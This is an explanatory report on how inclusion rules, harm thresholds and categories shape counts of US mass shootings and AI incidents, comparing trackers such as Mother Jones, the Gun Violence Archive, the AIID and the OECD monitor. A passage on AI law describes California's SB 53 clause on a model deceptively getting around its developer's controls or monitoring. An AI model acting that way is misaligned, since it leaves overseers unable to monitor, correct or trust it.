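# Counting mass killings and AI incidents: how changing definitions affect the trends

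## What databases of mass killings and AI incidents record

A mass killing is the intentional killing of several people in one event, by any means. Most sources require at least three or four deaths, not counting the killer. A mass shooting is a shooting with several victims, but sources disagree on how many victims are required and whether they must die. An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system plays a part in harm, and some definitions also include events that nearly caused harm. No public agency keeps a complete list of any of these. Researchers, journalists and nonprofit groups collect police records, news stories and court filings, decide which events qualify, and count them by year. People then use the yearly totals as evidence that a problem is growing or shrinking.

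Every database's total depends on its inclusion rule, the written or customary test for whether an event is counted. The Trace (2024), a news outlet that covers gun violence, reported that one month into 2024 there had been 32 mass shootings in the United States, or five, or none, depending on the definition.

### Sources on mass killings in the United States

The FBI's Supplementary Homicide Reports are the oldest of the main sources. Police departments voluntarily send the FBI details of the homicides they handle, including the weapon, the age and sex of the victim and offender, and the relationship between the two. The reports cover homicide in general, so researchers studying mass killings must pick out the cases with enough victims.

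The Gun Violence Archive, a nonprofit tracker, defines a mass shooting as one in which four or more people are shot, whether killed or wounded, not counting the shooter. The magazine Mother Jones keeps a much narrower list of public attacks going back to 1982. It leaves out most shootings that grew out of robbery, gang conflict or domestic violence, and it lowered its minimum from four deaths to three for attacks from 2013 onward.

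Northeastern University's *Mass Killing Database*, which the criminologist James Alan Fox launched with USA Today and the Associated Press, covers killings since 2006, by any method, in which at least four victims died within 24 hours. Fox's team divides the mass shootings into public shootings and two nonpublic types, those related to family and those related to another felony. The family type includes familicides, in which several members of one family are killed, usually in a home. Mother Jones mostly omits familicides, so the two sources differ in the kinds of violence they count as well as in their numbers.

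The US government has no official definition of "mass shooting", as The Trace explains. The FBI defines "mass murder" and "active shooter", which are separate concepts, and Congress defined "mass killings" in 2012 for a limited purpose.

### Sources on AI incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit. Members of the public submit reports, and human editors decide what to do with them. The founders deliberately kept the first collection broad. The AIID's *About* page gives as examples a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that sets off a market crash, and a facial recognition system that leads to an innocent person's arrest.

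The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which draws on news articles and works automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service groups articles about the same event into clusters, and language models then sort the AI-related clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated material.

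A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC), also accepts submissions from the public. Its definition covers sudden events that become public and cause "or potentially" cause harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this definition alongside the others.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to reclassify the AIID's records by risk, cause and severity, and collects no incidents itself. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* puts the number of reclassified incidents at 1,600. Charts from the tracker and the AIID are therefore not independent evidence. If volunteers submit more deepfake scams this year than last, both charts will show the increase. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that voluntary reporting leaves some sampling bias in the data.

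*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID in spring 2026, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM). Both databases have grown since. AIM listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026, up from 14,530 in the spring. Some of that increase may come from older events, because the OECD has been reclassifying events from before November 2024 with its current method.

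Incident numbers are the best recent guide to the size of the AI Incident Database (AIID). Its *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page had reached Incident 1697 by September 21, 2026, and its *Large language model developers* page lists an Incident 1783. These numbers are probably slightly higher than the total number of incidents in the database, because editors retire a number when they merge duplicate records.

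In the spring figures, AIM had more than six incidents for each one in the AIID. Mengesha and colleagues think the two databases draw on substantially overlapping news sources, and they found many more duplicates in AIM. They also found more composite reports there, which are stories about many cases or a general pattern filed as one event. The ratio is therefore not evidence that the OECD has found six times as much harm.

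### Near harm in the AIID and OECD definitions

The AIID defines an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The OECD's definition requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several kinds of harm: injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses a separate term, "AI hazard", for cases where harm has not happened but plausibly could. The AIID also has a separate category, "issue", for harm that has not yet occurred or been detected.

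| What happened | AIID | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system contributed to actual harm | Incident | Incident |
| Harm nearly followed, and something outside the system prevented it | Incident | Hazard |
| A credible risk exists, with no harmful or nearly harmful event | Issue | Hazard |

The AIID and the OECD differ on the middle row. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes a person who is about to send money after a scam call with a cloned voice when a bank employee steps in. The AIID counts this as an incident. Under the OECD's wording, it can only be a hazard because no harm followed. Among near harms, the guide counts a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not one that detects its own fault and shuts down, because in that case a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

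One classification of 100 early incidents, hosted by the AI Incident Database, lists 41 that caused harm, 15 near misses and 44 where the coders could not tell which. An analyst who dropped the near misses to match the OECD's rule would keep at most 85 of the 100, and as few as 41 if all the unclear cases were also near misses. The range is this wide mainly because many of the incidents were thinly reported.

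Adding AIM's hazards to its incidents does not make the OECD's figure comparable with the AIID's either, because AIM's "hazard" category covers much more than near misses. In November 2026 it included a German official's forecast that AI might eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components. Atherton and McGregor tell AIID editors to presume that forecasts fall outside the incident collection. The OECD's headline figure of 18,935 therefore includes both cases in which people lost money and warnings about the 2040s.

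### Events, reports and records

A report is a document that describes an event, and a record is the event's entry in a database. One mass shooting may produce hundreds of articles, a police statement and a trial transcript, but still have only one record. Similarly, Atherton and McGregor instruct the AIID's editors to add a later lawsuit, recall or apology to the existing record instead of opening a new one. In September 2026, the newest report on the AIID's home page was number 7977 and the highest incident number was 1697, which suggests an average of between four and five reports per incident.

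The three also have different dates. Local television in Kansas reported in October 2022 that police had arrested a lieutenant for using a licence-plate reader system to monitor his estranged wife. The AIID added that report in September 2026. The case therefore falls in 2022 or earlier on a chart by date of event, but contributes to a rise in 2026 on a chart by date of entry.

AIM uses "event" differently, to mean a cluster of articles grouped by its news supplier. A cluster does not always correspond to one occurrence. The OECD adds articles to a cluster for four days and warns that later coverage is likely to become a separate event, so a story that returns to the news when a lawsuit begins can produce a second record. One record can also cover many occurrences. AIM has a single incident record for a survey which found that employers had asked 19.1% of US workers replaced by AI to come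 back. That record covers a great many dismissals, in workplaces it does not name.

### Four factors behind a recorded count

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of AI incidents runs together three things: how widely people use AI systems, how often harm occurs for a given amount of use, and how likely anyone is to notice and report it. Splitting the reporting part in two, so that the inclusion rule stands by itself, gives an identity that fits mass killings as well:

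recorded count = exposure × events per unit of exposure × share found × share that meets the inclusion rule

The split follows a sequence that the same researchers describe. A harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise it as an AI failure, a record of it has to survive, that record has to reach a person who reports it, and the report has to reach the database. These five steps determine the share found. The inclusion rule is the final step, which checks that the report fits the database's scope.

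**Exposure** is the amount of opportunity for harm. For mass killings, the usual measure is population. The United States had about 227 million residents in 1980 and about 331 million in 2020, so the yearly count would have risen by 46% if the risk per person had stayed constant. For AI, the unit might be miles driven or conversations held. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and about 12 million in 2025.

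**Events per unit of exposure** measures the danger itself, which is normally what policy is meant to change. Red-flag laws, for example, let a court have guns taken from a person it considers dangerous, and where such a law works, fewer attacks occur per million residents. The criminologist Jaclyn Schildkraut told The Trace that these laws can be highly effective against a planned attack whose warning signs people have pieced together, but can do nothing about a fight that turns into a shooting within seconds. In the chatbot case, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the system encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number rose by two thirds, while the rate fell from about 60 in every 100 conversations about self-harm to about 33. These figures are rough because they extrapolate from OpenAI's data on its own users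 to every chatbot, but they show how a harm can become more common while each use becomes safer.

**The share found** is the proportion of events that reach the database. Florida's homicides are missing from the national Supplementary Homicide Reports for many years, so a mass killing there could be missing too. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes becoming curious about manipulated videos around Kosovo's election and then working backward through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 incident IDs that the AIID added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a place.

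**The share that meets the inclusion rule** is the proportion of found events that the database then includes. In the 2022 New York subway shooting, the gunman wounded ten people and killed none. The shooting meets the Gun Violence Archive's rule but fails any rule that requires deaths. A similar AI case is Qantas's decision to cut 850 corporate jobs as it outsourced work and brought in AI. AIM labelled that an incident on the ground that AI had contributed to the job losses. An AIID editor would have to consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without AI, and could decide either way because the work was also being outsourced.

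Because the factors multiply, modest changes in several of them can produce a large change in the count. Suppose exposure grows by 10% and the danger stays the same. Meanwhile, better searching raises the share of events found from 50% to 60%, and a looser rule raises the share accepted from 60% to 75%. The count then rises by 65% (1.1 × 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.65), although only 10% more events took place. Dividing the count by population or miles driven would remove the 10% growth in exposure but leave a 50% rise. This arithmetic assumes one record per event, which doesn't hold when there are duplicates or composite reports.

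A database can miss most events and still give a sound trend, so long as it misses the same share every year and applies the same rule. Definition drift, a change over time in the rule or categories or in how people apply them, breaks that condition. An abrupt change produces a series break, after which the numbers no longer measure what they did before. The AI Incident Database (AIID) describes its criteria as "adaptive", with a growing set of rules, and contrasts this with aviation, where definitions are clear and deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. AIM replaced its whole method of classification in November 2024. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AIID rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024.

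Have changing definitions distorted the measured trends in mass killings? Researchers have argued over those definitions for decades and can measure the effect of changing them. How much of what they learned applies to AI incidents, which often have no agreed victim, place or moment?

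## How much harm an event needs before it is counted

An inclusion rule's threshold is the least harm an event must cause to be counted. For mass killings in the United States, the threshold is usually four dead, three dead or four people shot, though some researchers set no minimum. Changing the number by one can change the total a great deal, because killings with few victims are much more common than those with many.

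### Where the American thresholds came from

The threshold of four deaths comes from the FBI, which in the 1980s defined "mass murder" as the killing of four or more people in one event at one location. It had separate terms for killers who moved from place to place without a pause and for those who killed again after a break. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How to Define Mass Shootings* (2024), which traces this history, there appears to be no research-based reason to prefer one number of deaths to another.

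In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. The next month President Obama signed a law that lets the FBI help investigate violent attacks when state or local officials ask. The law defines a "mass killing" as three or more killings in a single incident, with or without a gun. This definition determines when federal agents may assist, and Congress did not set up a count based on it. In 2022 Congress also defined "mass shooting", again with at least three deaths, but only for deciding benefit claims from police officers, firefighters and chaplains traumatised by such an event.

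Most trackers have kept the threshold at four deaths, including the Washington Post, the Associated Press, USA Today and the campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety. The Cato Institute notes that the Violence Prevention Project, whose data go back to 1966, also requires four.

The Gun Violence Archive, which bases its threshold on the number of people shot rather than killed, lists 1,965 mass shootings for 2021 to 2023. The FBI lists 40 "active shooter" attacks that killed three or more people in the same three years. The difference in threshold explains only part of the gap, because the FBI category also leaves out gang and domestic shootings.

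A definition with no minimum number of deaths can still produce a short list. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Mass Shooting Factsheet* counts shootings in public or populated places with several victims, dead or wounded, whom the attacker chose at random or for their symbolic value. The institute found 509 between 1966 and December 2025. The Gun Violence Archive counted an average of 655 mass shootings a year from 2021 to 2023, more than the institute found in six decades.

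### Twelve definitions applied to one source

The Congressional Research Service took the Gun Violence Archive's records for 2014 to 2023, kept the shootings it could confirm from several sources, and counted them under twelve definitions. Every count uses the same records, so the differences between them come from the definitions, not from one database finding events that another missed.

| Least harm required | All circumstances | Public attacks only | Public and family | Public and other felony |
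|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four people killed | 258 | 99 | 207 | 143 |
| Four people killed or wounded | 4,585 | 3,769 | 4,026 | 4,307 |
| Several people targeted, even if nobody was hit | 10,580 | 7,477 | 7,773 | 10,259 |

"Other felony" here means shootings in the course of another crime, such as robbery, gang violence or terrorism. The largest figure is 107 times the smallest, mostly because of the harm threshold. Changing the threshold from four people killed to four people shot multiplies the first column by 18. Within a row, the choice of circumstances changes the total by at most a factor of 2.6.

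Lowering the threshold enlarges the sample but also changes the kind of violence in it. Family and domestic killings make up 42% of the shootings with four deaths but less than 6% of those with four people shot, because shootings within families are deadlier.

The public-only figures in the lower two rows are probably too high. When the Congressional Research Service could confirm a shooting but not its circumstances, it still counted the shooting but removed the label describing those circumstances, so a gang shooting whose motive nobody could verify would remain among the public attacks.

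### Four databases in 2017

Booty, O'Dwyer and colleagues (2019), in *Describing a "mass shooting"*, compared four databases' counts of mass shootings in 2017. The Gun Violence Archive listed 346, the FBI's Supplementary Homicide Reports 22, Everytown 18 and Mother Jones 11. When the researchers removed every event with fewer than four deaths, the Archive's total fell to 24 and Mother Jones's to 5. The other two totals did not change because those databases already used that threshold. The ratio between the highest and lowest counts fell from about 31 to 1 to about 5 to 1.

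The smaller numbers leave out much of the harm. The 322 shootings that dropped out of the Archive's list had killed 246 people, more than half of the list's 437 deaths, and wounded another 1,317.

Booty and colleagues applied the same death threshold to all four databases but left their other criteria unchanged. Mother Jones still excluded private and family killings, which largely explains why it had 5 events when the others had 18 to 24. The other three totals are similar, but the databases list different events. Everytown and the FBI's reports used the same threshold from the start, yet they shared only 10 shootings. Together they list 30 different events, more than any one of the four databases, so two databases can have similar totals and both miss many events.

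At least one of the 30 is a mistake. The FBI's data list seven deaths in a shooting in Jonesboro, Arkansas, but news coverage at the time reported one death and six people wounded. Someone had evidently entered the wounded as dead. An error like this barely changes a count of people shot, but it can make an event meet a threshold of four deaths. The researchers also found errors in the Archive, where some records counted the gunman among the victims despite a rule against it. Their article gives the FBI's 2008 definition of mass murder as "three or more" killings, but the Congressional Research Service quotes the FBI as writing four.

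### What one death changes

The choice between three deaths and four matters most when a count covers every kind of killing. Mei, McCutcheon and Iratzoqui searched the 2021 records of the National Incident-Based Reporting System, in which police agencies log the details of each crime. They found 166 incidents with at least three homicide victims and 48 with at least four, so lowering the threshold from four deaths to three multiplied the count by about 3.5.

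In Mother Jones's data for 2021, lowering the threshold from four deaths to three does not change the count, because all six attacks the magazine lists killed at least four people. Over a longer period, the lower threshold adds some attacks to the magazine's count, but proportionally far fewer than it adds to the police records. The ratio between a count at three deaths and a count at four therefore varies with the type of killing and the year.

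### The Mother Jones series before and after 2013

Mother Jones built its database in 2012, after a gunman attacked a cinema in Aurora, Colorado. It initially required four deaths because the FBI and leading criminologists did. Mother Jones' *A Guide to Mass Shootings in America* explains that the editors lowered the threshold to three for attacks from January 2013, to match the new federal law. They kept the four-death threshold for earlier attacks, and they warn that any analysis of attack frequency should account for the change.

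The spreadsheet that Mother Jones (2012) publishes alongside the guide gives the number of deaths in each attack, so a reader can apply the old threshold. It lists 87 attacks from 2013 to 2023. Exactly three victims died in 28 of them, and these would not have been counted under the old threshold.

| Years | Attacks as published | Attacks with at least four deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2001 | 24 | 24 |
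| 2002–2012 | 29 | 29 |
| 2013–2023 | 87 | 59 |

The published number of attacks tripled between the second period and the third. It would still have doubled if four deaths had been required throughout. Lowering the threshold exaggerated the rise by adding 28 of the 58 extra attacks in the published series.

The distortion can be worse over short periods. Between 2016 and 2017, the published count nearly doubled from 6 to 11, while the number of attacks with at least four deaths rose only from 4 to 5.

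Someone looking for a sudden jump in the count when the threshold changed would miss the break in the series. The count fell from seven in 2012 to five in 2013, the first year of the lower threshold. The change added no cases that year because no attack killed exactly three people. The first attack to qualify only under the lower threshold was at Fort Hood, Texas, in April 2014.

An analyst can remove the three-death attacks after 2012 but cannot add the earlier ones, because the magazine never collected them. The guide acknowledges that there were many similar attacks with fewer deaths. A consistent series from this source therefore has to use the higher death threshold.

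People who reuse the data often leave out the warning. A chart by the public radio organisation PRI, *Mass shootings in the US, 1982 - 2016*, states that the threshold fell in 2013. But the Atlanta Journal-Constitution republished the list up to 2017 and defined a mass shooting as one with at least four deaths, although the database held 12 attacks with three deaths by the end of that year. Voronoi's *Who Commits Mass Shootings in America?* repeated the mistake in 2026, counting 159 attacks and stating that all of them met a definition of four or more deaths.

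### Counting deaths or counting intent

Criminologists disagree about whether a threshold should rest on deaths. James Alan Fox and Emma Fridel defended the traditional threshold of four deaths in *Keeping with Tradition* (2022). As the Congressional Research Service summarises their case, death and injury differ in kind, and using a single label for both misleads people and frightens them more than the facts justify. They also argue that a lower threshold adds many more events with less complete records, especially in research on past decades.

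In *Mass Outcome or Mass Intent?*, published the same year, Emily Greene-Colozzi and Jason Silva took the opposite position. They argue that the number of dead describes how an attack turned out, and that researchers should study what the attacker intended. Their definition covers one or two offenders who attack a public or populated place within 24 hours and choose at least some victims at random or for symbolic value. An attack that kills four or more people qualifies without further proof of intent. If fewer than four die, the attacker's behaviour must show an intention to claim many victims. Attacks that never took place can also qualify, but family killings and shootings linked to other crimes cannot.

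In July 2024, a 16-year-old allegedly fired several times into a group of people at a mall in Davenport, Iowa. Two people were hurt, including the shooter, and nobody died. This was not a mass shooting under a death threshold or the Gun Violence Archive's rule. A researcher who counts by intent would first have to establish what the teenager meant to do.

Whether a fourth victim survives can depend on chance, such as the gunman's aim or the distance to a trauma unit. If surgeons save more people with gunshot wounds than they did in 1985, a threshold of four deaths is now harder to reach, and the count could fall even if the definition and the number of attacks stay the same.

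The high threshold also leaves few events to study. Ninety-nine fatal public shootings in ten years is about one per state every five years, so researchers have very little data for testing the effect of a state's gun law. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, reviewed thousands of studies of gun policy and found almost no good evidence on what reduces mass shootings. The Congressional Research Service attributes much of this lack of evidence to differences in how studies define the events.

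Some researchers take a middle position and would count injuries. Booty and colleagues want a federal definition of four or more people killed or wounded, whatever the place or motive, because the statistics otherwise leave out survivors. In the 2023–2024 Congress, all four bills that defined a mass shooting also set a minimum of three or four victims and required no deaths.

For a trend over several decades, Fox and Fridel have the better argument. A shooting that killed four people in 1985 left newspaper stories and police files, while a man who fired into a crowd and missed may have left only a paragraph in a local paper. Counting attacks by intent would then show a rise simply because recent failures are easier to find. Intent is also a matter of judgement, and coders may become more or less generous over the years. For preventing attacks, Greene-Colozzi and Silva's approach is more useful,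 since researchers can learn as much from a failed plot as from a successful one.

### Thresholds in AI law

Lawmakers now setting thresholds for AI incidents face the same disagreement. Sidhu and colleagues compare the main thresholds. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of any "serious incident". California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems), uses the term "critical safety incident". The table shows both definitions alongside the one the OECD uses for its monitor.

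| Kind of harm | OECD "AI incident" | EU "serious incident" | California "critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or injury | Any injury or harm to health | Death or serious harm to health | Death or bodily injury after someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, or after loss of control of the model |
| Critical infrastructure | Disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption | Only if a catastrophic risk comes about |
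| Rights | Violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | Breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights | None |
| Property | Harm to property, communities or the environment | Serious harm to property or the environment | Only if a catastrophic risk comes about |
| Deception of the developer by a model, without harm | None | None | Included if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

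A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. California's first clause counts the theft of weights only if someone is hurt as a result.

The EU's definition has nearly the same structure as the OECD's, but with adjectives added. The OECD counts "disruption", while the EU requires "serious and irreversible disruption", so a failure that shut down part of a power grid for an afternoon would be an OECD incident but probably not a serious incident in EU law. These adjectives set the minimum level of harm, as the number four does in the FBI's definition, but they leave much more room for argument. The clause on fundamental rights has no such adjective, so read literally it covers any breach, however small, while an injury has to be serious.

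An early version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act tied safety incidents to "critical harm," meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. Legislators dropped that test when they amended the act and adopted California's definition instead. California's law, SB 53, still uses numbers in its definition of a catastrophic risk, which is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

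California's clause on deception comes close to Greene-Colozzi and Silva's position. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody is harmed. The developer has 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office. Deception that a test was designed to bring out does not count. Evidence is harder to get than in a shooting, where police can find weapons, messages and witnesses. Most of the evidence about an AI model is in the developer's own logs, so a company that monitors its models closely may report more incidents than a careless competitor.

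### Which lessons carry over to AI incidents

Legal thresholds spread into data they were not written for. Congress set a threshold of three deaths for when the FBI could help local police, and within a few years a magazine was using it in a chart of mass shootings. AI law could have the same effect, because companies will keep records of whatever they have to report and researchers will be tempted to match their databases to the official category. If the OECD's monitor adopted the EU's wording, it would exclude minor injuries and short disruptions, and its count would fall even if AI systems had not improved. Counts could also rise without AI systems getting worse if a database that required actual harm began to include the cases of deception covered by California's law.

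Anyone can rebuild the Mother Jones series with a consistent threshold of four deaths, because each entry records how many people died. A series of AI incidents is harder to repair this way, because no single count can rank harms as different as a wrongful arrest, a stolen pension and a model that deceives its developer.

The laws do not provide a common scale of harm either. Under the EU's act, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days for anything else. These deadlines rank incidents by urgency, and it would be strange to infer from them that damage to infrastructure is worse than a death. New York's early test used thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, which works out at $10 million a person. California's figures come to about $20 million a person. The legislators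 probably did not intend to put a price on death or injury, but the twofold difference shows how much attempts at a common scale can vary, and neither state gives a figure for violations of rights.

Existing labels help only a little. Sidhu and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database has several classification schemes, including one that separates tangible from intangible harm, but that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. An analyst could keep only the incidents labelled severe in the MIT tracker, but the threshold would depend on how the tracker's language model rates a lost job compared with an injury, and a new version might rate them differently.

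The method used to count mass killings works for AI incidents only when the harm is death. An analyst could count each year the AI incidents that caused at least one death, much as Fox's team counts killings with at least four. That count would leave out the Kansas police lieutenant who tracked his estranged wife with a licence-plate reader, as well as a fraud that emptied a thousand bank accounts.

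## Sorting events by method, motive, setting and cause

Two killings with the same number of dead can appear in different statistics because most databases also sort events by weapon, place and motive. Some use these categories only to label events they have already counted. Mother Jones uses them as part of its rule for including events, so changing a category can change the total as well as the breakdown.

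### Guns only or any means

The Congressional Research Service notes that the FBI's definition of mass murder does not specify a weapon. That definition, like the ones Congress and Northeastern use for mass killing, therefore includes stabbings and arson attacks, which a count of mass shootings leaves out.

Counting only shootings can create a trend over a long period. In *Patterns and Prevalence of Mass Murder in Twentieth-Century America*, the criminologist Grant Duwe (2004) examined 909 mass killings in the United States between 1900 and 1999. He found that killers in the first two thirds of the century were less likely to use guns than later ones. A count restricted to shootings therefore misses a larger share of the earlier killings, and it could rise even if the total number of mass killings had stayed flat.

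Some killers use more than one method. In 1913 Ernst August Wagner stabbed his wife and four children to death near Stuttgart, then drove to another town and shot at 20 people, killing at least nine, according to Live Science's *Mass Shootings Have Long History*. A database of shootings would record nine deaths, while one that covers killings by any method could record 14. The case is also hard to classify by motive and setting because Wagner killed his family at home and strangers in public.

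### Public, family and felony killings

American researchers mostly sort mass killings into three classes. A public killing happens somewhere like a school, restaurant or workplace. The killer chooses victims more or less indiscriminately, and the violence is an end in itself. In a family killing, the victims are mainly relatives or a partner, often at home. A felony killing happens in the course of another crime, such as a robbery or a drug dispute. The Congressional Research Service also puts terrorism and political violence in the felony class, which greatly affects comparisons between countries.

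The Congressional Research Service counted 258 shootings with at least four deaths from 2014 to 2023. Of these, 99 were public (38.4%), 108 were family killings (41.9%) and 44 were connected with another felony (17.1%). The other seven combined a family killing with armed robbery or drug violence. They appear only in the overall total, because the service's "public and family" definition excludes felonies and its "public and other felony" definition excludes family killings. Moving them into the felony class would increase it by 16%, from 44 to 51.

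The four groups add up to exactly 258, so there is no separate group for killings that fit none of them. A man who shoots four housemates in a quarrel over rent has not attacked a public place, killed his family or committed a robbery. If there were any such cases in those ten years, they must have been counted in one of the four groups.

Attacks that move between places are also hard to classify. The FBI identified nine cases between 2000 and 2013 in which the attacker killed family members and then continued shooting somewhere more public. Coders would call these family killings if they classified them by the first victims, but might call them public killings if they went by where most people died. The FBI's "active shooter" category also excludes attacks that had ended before police heard about them.

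The clearest cases fit every database's categories. Booty and colleagues compared four databases and found only two shootings from 2017 that appeared in all of them. One was the attack on a Las Vegas concert that killed 58 people, and the other was a shooting spree in Rancho Tehama, California, that killed six. Both took place in public, and neither was connected with gangs or drugs.

### Fox's criticism of the Mother Jones list

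Mother Jones counts public attacks and excludes shootings that stem from "more conventionally motivated crimes". Its editors want to examine what they call "a distinct phenomenon", not gun violence in general. This aim is reasonable because a school's plan for an armed intruder has little to do with a father who kills his children at home, and a combined figure would be little help in understanding either. The Gun Violence Archive instead includes shootings in all circumstances, to give all victims "equal importance".

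James Alan Fox criticized the magazine's figures soon after it published them. The list then had 62 mass shootings since 1982, including 25 since 2006 and seven in 2012, according to MPR News' *Mass shooting stats cooked, criminologist says*. When Fox added the family killings and other cases that the magazine had left out, the average was nearly 20 mass shootings a year, about ten times the magazine's, and there was no upward trend.

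Both series could be accurate. A rise from two public attacks in a typical year to seven is large for that class, but it adds only five events to a series that averages 20 and varies a lot from year to year. Fox was justified in saying that mass shootings as a whole had not become more common, but this does not refute a claim that public attacks had.

Fox's more damaging complaint is that Mother Jones treated two robberies from 1993 differently. The magazine included a robbery at a Chuck E. Cheese restaurant in which a former employee killed four people, but left out one at a Brown's Chicken restaurant in which robbers killed seven. Fox guessed that the editors excluded the second because it had two perpetrators, or because the gunmen had no earlier connection to the restaurant. Either reason could serve as a rule if the editors wrote it down and applied it to every case. Excluding robberies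 would have removed both cases. Perhaps the editors thought the former employee was taking revenge on his workplace, which is a judgement about motive. In a list that averages two attacks a year, one such judgement can change a year's total by half.

### Duwe's two waves

Before Duwe's study, researchers had paid little attention to mass murders committed earlier than 1965, and many believed that an unprecedented wave began in the mid-1960s. Duwe searched the New York Times for earlier cases and combined them with the FBI's homicide reports. Duwe found that mass killings were fairly common in the 1920s and 1930s, became rarer in the 1940s and 1950s, and rose again from the mid-1960s. Duwe told Discovery News, in a story that Live Science republished, that 1929 had the highest rate of any year since 1900.

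The first wave consisted mostly of family killings and massacres connected with other felonies, which newspapers covered less than public shootings, then as now. The second wave had more public shootings. It began around the time Charles Whitman killed 14 people from a tower at the University of Texas in 1966, and it lasted until the mid-1990s. Even so, public shootings have generally made up only 10% to 15% of American mass killings. Duwe counted a little over 40 public shootings in the 1990s and fewer than 30 in the following decade.

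A researcher who counts only public shootings will miss most of the first wave, and may conclude that mass murder began in the 1960s. Duwe suggests that earlier scholars made this mistake because public killings had become more common and the press covered them sensationally.

In *Patterns and prevalence of lethal mass violence*, Duwe (2020) contends that "mass shooting" is a new name for mass murder, and that public attacks have shaped how Americans think about both. Of the 845 mass shootings from 1976 to 2018 that Duwe studied, only 158 (19%) were public, although the term brings to mind a stranger firing into a crowd.

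The classes also have different histories. Relative to population, mass shootings of all kinds were most frequent in the late 1980s and early 1990s, while public mass shootings became more frequent and more deadly in the decade before 2018. The argument about renaming is convincing for the total, but Duwe's own figures show that public mass shootings increased.

Public attacks were 19% of Duwe's mass shootings and 38.4% of the Congressional Research Service's more recent ones. Some of this difference is probably real growth. But Duwe required a public location, and the service may have counted some private quarrels as public attacks, so the doubling can't be treated as a trend.

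### The American share of the world's mass shooters

The choice of which events to include in a category has its largest effect in a dispute between the criminologist Adam Lankford and the economists John Lott and Carlisle Moody. Lankford calculated in 2016 that the United States had less than 5% of the world's people but 31% of its public mass shooters between 1966 and 2012. Lott and Moody (2019), in *Is the United States an Outlier in Public Mass Shootings?*, examined 1998 to 2012 and put the American share at less than 1% of shooters and less than 3% of attacks.

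The two sides cover different years, but most of the gap comes from which events they count. According to Lott and Moody, Lankford left out almost all terrorism outside the United States and most attacks with more than one shooter, both of which they included. Lankford (2019) replied in *Confirmation That the United States Has Six Times Its Global Share of Public Mass Shooters* that their data also contained massacres by soldiers, paramilitaries and rebels, including attacks by hundreds of members of the Lord's Resistance Army, an armed group from Uganda.

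In Lott and Moody's data, the American share is smaller for shooters than for attacks. This is partly because a massacre by 200 fighters counts as one attack but adds 200 shooters to the rest of the world's total, while a typical American attack adds one shooter to the American total.

Lankford then sorted their data and kept only the shooters who had attacked alone. The United States' share of these shooters was more than six times its share of the world's population. That works out at over 27%, close to the original 31%. Booty and colleagues report a similar result from an earlier test, in which the Washington Post removed terrorism from Lott's cases and the figures moved closer to Lankford's.

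The two sides differ little on the facts, and Lott and Moody accept that the United States has a relatively large number of lone attackers. The dispute is over whether a rebel who takes part in a village massacre belongs in the same category as a student who opens fire in a classroom. Lankford, in *The Importance of Analyzing Public Mass Shooters Separately from Other Attackers*, compares combining them to treating tornadoes and hurricanes as one type of storm. The Rockefeller Institute's *Public Mass Shootings Around the World* also separates them, on the ground that organised terrorism and battles over sovereignty fall outside the traditional American definition.

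Lankford's class is better for questions about American gun policy, since few background-check laws would affect a rebel army. It is a poor guide to where people are most likely to die in a mass attack. It also partly determines the result, because in a country with a civil war, a violent young man may join a militia, and a rule that counts only lone attackers will then exclude him.

Lott and Moody also have a fair complaint about how Lankford described his definition. They say he claimed to use the conventional definitions of the FBI and the New York police, which do not contain all of those exclusions. Lott told The Washington Times (2018) that Lankford would not share his data, so other researchers could not find out why the numbers differed. Lott and Moody published their own data, which allowed Lankford to re-sort it and test the narrower class.

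### What AI taxonomies sort by

AI incidents have no weapon, and often nobody intended any harm, so researchers have had to sort them in other ways. A taxonomy is a set of categories with rules for assigning events to them. Sidhu and colleagues divide the main taxonomies of AI incidents into those that classify incidents by cause and those that do so by harm.

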